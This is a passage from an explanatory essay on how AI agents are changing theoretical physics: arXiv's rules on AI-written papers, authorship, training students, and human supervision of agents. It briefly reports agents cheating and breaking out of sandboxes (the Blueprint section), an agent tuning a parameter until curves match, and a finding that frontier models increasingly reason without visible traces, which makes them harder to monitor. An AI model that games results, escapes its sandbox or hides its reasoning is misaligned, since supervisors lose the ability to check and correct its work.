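arXiv has never reviewed papers in detail. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, calls its method the "one look approximation to peer review", as Data & Society reports in *On arXiv, an Influx of AI Slop Pits Surface Against Substance*. A volunteer moderator scans a paper for signs that the author doesn't know the field. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says that the moderator usually just glances at the title and abstract and often knows the people involved. New authors get a closer look. A glance tells a moderator much less now that an agent can write a competent abstract for a bad paper.

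In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked model output. The evidence must be "incontrovertible", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Suspended authors may then have to get papers, typically three, through peer review before arXiv will take their work. Research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The ban also catches only careless authors, because a paper with a wrong jet function but correct references would pass.

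On 1 October arXiv added a limit of two submissions per person per month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted in a post on the rules. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having members take turns submitting. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools, and says that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

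Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). This was 4% more than in September, but only 1% more per day because October is longer. We can't tell from one month whether the limit slowed the growth, because nobody knows what October's total would have been without it.

Journals face the same influx and have slower procedures for handling it. A commenter on Woit's blog who signs as "thphys" describes a huge increase in poor submissions over the past year or two. The commenter notes that arXiv reconsiders a rejected paper if a reputable journal publishes it, which gives the author of a bad paper a reason to try journals until one accepts. Woit thought he had found such a case in *Nuclear Physics B*, partly because software rated a paragraph 84% likely to be AI-written. The particle theorist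 Alessandro Strumia objected that many authors use AI just to fix their grammar, which could trigger the same software.

### Who answers for a paper

arXiv does not accept a model as an author, which is why Claude is missing from the author list of Schwartz's C-parameter preprint. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same position in 2023, on the grounds that a program cannot take responsibility for a paper. The people who sign are responsible for all of it. CERN Courier reports that arXiv typically holds co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

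These rules settle whom to blame, but readers cannot learn from a signature how much the signer checked. Some authors now also describe what they and the model each did. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, posted a proof about chiral fermions, particles whose left- and right-handed versions behave differently. In a statement quoted by Woit in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Craig writes that he proposed the strategy, that GPT-6 Astra led the final proof after several rounds with him and outside experts, and that he extensively rewrote Astra's text. A referee who reads this knows which parts to check most carefully. Hsu's acknowledgements, by contrast, described GPT-5 mainly as a checker and formatter, although it had supplied the central idea.

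### How students learn to judge a result

Supervision also depends on a supply of physicists who can do it. Schwartz recognised a wrong formula because he had spent years deriving similar ones. Students have traditionally built this judgement through long calculations, many of which agents now do faster. Kagan-Kans reports that Emre Onur Kahya, a physicist in Istanbul, said Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. The work had taken him a year and 500 pages by hand.

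Andreas Karch told Kagan-Kans that students who do enough mechanical problems eventually understand the concepts behind them, and that he doesn't see how young people can skip that step. Suvrat Raju has stopped taking new PhD students until he has a better idea of what they will face. Some students already earn $80 to $100 an hour writing problems to train AI, which Karch calls good extra money but not a career (Huxiu reports both men's remarks).

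Others expect agents to make learning easier. Qi argues that papers leave out much of a researcher's skill, such as how to choose a direction or tell an error from a discovery, and that until now students could learn it only by working beside an expert. He thinks models can learn some of this skill and make it widely available. Several physicists who replied to Woit's request for experiences already find it easier to enter unfamiliar subfields. Chethan Krishnan writes that he used to drop ideas that led too far from what he knew, and now does so less often.

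An anonymous commenter in the same discussion found ChatGPT's explanations rather shallow on subjects they understood well, but knowledgeable on subjects they did not. This is a reason for caution, because students are nearly always studying subjects they don't yet understand well. Established physicists like Krishnan can rely on judgement they developed without agents, so their good experiences don't show that a beginner using agents would develop it too. Nobody has yet compared students trained with and without agents, and the first students trained with them will not supervise anyone for several years.

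Raju is less gloomy than his pause suggests. He said in a talk that physicists of his generation learned to "shut up and calculate", and that AI may give them time to stop and think. Daniel Harlow is not sad to see the old way of working end. Neither explains how a newcomer would learn to think well about physics without having calculated much.

### The case for less supervision

Some physicists would turn the argument around and ask why the human should be the one who checks. Experts make mistakes too, as about five of the 50 solutions in TheoPhysEval showed. Karch, who had written one of the faulty ones, now gives Astra one of his old papers every day. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he told Kagan-Kans. He did not say how many of the comments were real errors and how many were quibbles. But this is a cheap and sensible use of an agent, because the author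 of a paper can usually tell whether an objection to it is right. (OpenAI gives Karch his subscription for free.)

The models are also improving quickly. In Raju's preliminary results in September, the leading models solved about 60% of his problems. When the full set was ready soon afterwards, Astra scored nearly 90%, even before the corrections. A physicist who signs as Moshe wrote on Woit's blog that any verdict on the models' failings goes out of date within weeks. Schwartz is certain that by the summer of 2027 AI will do most of the creative steps and write papers from start to finish. He expects that a year later people will no longer understand what it is doing. On this view, requiring a person to inspect every step will soon take more effort than it saves, and Claude's nine-loop amplitude shows that the requirement is already unnecessary for some problems.

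Avasthi makes a similar case against arXiv's limit. Before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited how many were written. She argues that by restoring a limit, arXiv makes the amount of science that enters the record depend on its volunteers' hours. She considers AI-assisted work human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the results. For her own piece, she had Claude organise her complaints into a first draft, then argued with it and revised.

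The usual reply is that the harmful errors are the ones that look right. Emil Martinec, a string theorist who uses Claude, says half-jokingly in the same discussion that it makes mistakes ten times faster than he can. He finds it tremendously useful, but says it "needs a firm guiding hand because it has zero physical intuition". He has it restate the problem in its own words and write a plan. He then revises the plan with it and works in stages with clear milestones.

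Better models would solve only part of this problem. Suppose 10 of every 100 papers in a field contain a serious error, and agents then cut the error rate to 3% while raising output fivefold. Each paper is much less likely to be wrong, but the field now has 15 wrong papers instead of 10, and the remaining errors are probably harder to spot. Whether this is an improvement depends on how readers use the papers. It is fine for a theorist who rederives whatever she needs, but worse for an agent that starts from a published formula, as Gemini and GLM did with the five-dimensional black string.

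### Reading an agent's reasoning

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A supervisor who tries to save time by reading an agent's written reasoning for the point where it went wrong may therefore not find it.

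If a model can do several steps of a calculation without writing them down, the record may omit the faulty step, so a clean record is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. A record that does show a problem is still useful. For example, if it shows the agent trying values of *α* until the curves match, the supervisor knows exactly what to ask about.

It is safer to ask for work that can be checked regardless of how the agent produced it, such as a full written derivation, code that someone else can run, or a log of the commands the agent actually executed. A reader can check whether each line of a derivation follows from the last, so the detailed derivations that Schwartz demanded from Claude would have been just as useful if Claude had done all its thinking silently. The drawback is that someone has to read this material, and physicists' time is short.

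### Sharing the work

Fleming and colleagues think that particle theorists can't deal with this in their usual groups of one professor and a few students. Their *Blueprint*, dated 21 October 2026, links recent cases of agents cheating or breaking out of their sandboxes to a possible lack of human oversight, and argues that a larger community could supply more of it. It proposes three steps:

1. The theory groups at the American national laboratories hold a meeting before the end of 2026 to decide what to share, including access to models and tests of their reliability.
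2. The laboratories set up a shared repository of agents' work, with the prompts, code, failures and human corrections.
3. They connect it to the similar system that experimental physicists are building.

The paper also calls for funding to give students and postdocs access to the best models. It describes this access as essential because freely downloadable models lag six months to a year behind. It recommends that graduate courses teach both the use of AI tools and the principles behind them, but doesn't say which calculations students should still do by hand.

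Theorists have tried the general approach before. More than 20 years ago, American physicists who simulate the strong force on a grid formed USQCD, which is still running, to share computers and software. Shared tests such as Collider-Bench and CritPt also exist, though TheoPhysEval shows how quickly a test can become too easy. The meeting and the repository were still only plans when the paper came out.

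Of these proposals, the repository would help supervisors most directly. Schwartz never counted how often three models were wrong together, and Nguyen had to reconstruct from memory who had suggested each repair. With records from hundreds of projects, physicists could see which errors recur and which checks catch them, and use that to decide how to spend their limited time.

It would need people to share their unfinished work, but they now have more reason to keep it private. Karch told Kagan-Kans that anyone who hears your idea can now set an agent to work on it at once, so a person with a big idea has to keep much quieter about it. Zhou expects physicists to retreat to private channels and conversations at the coffee machine. Some of the senior colleagues who once urged him to read arXiv every day now tell him they have stopped reading it.
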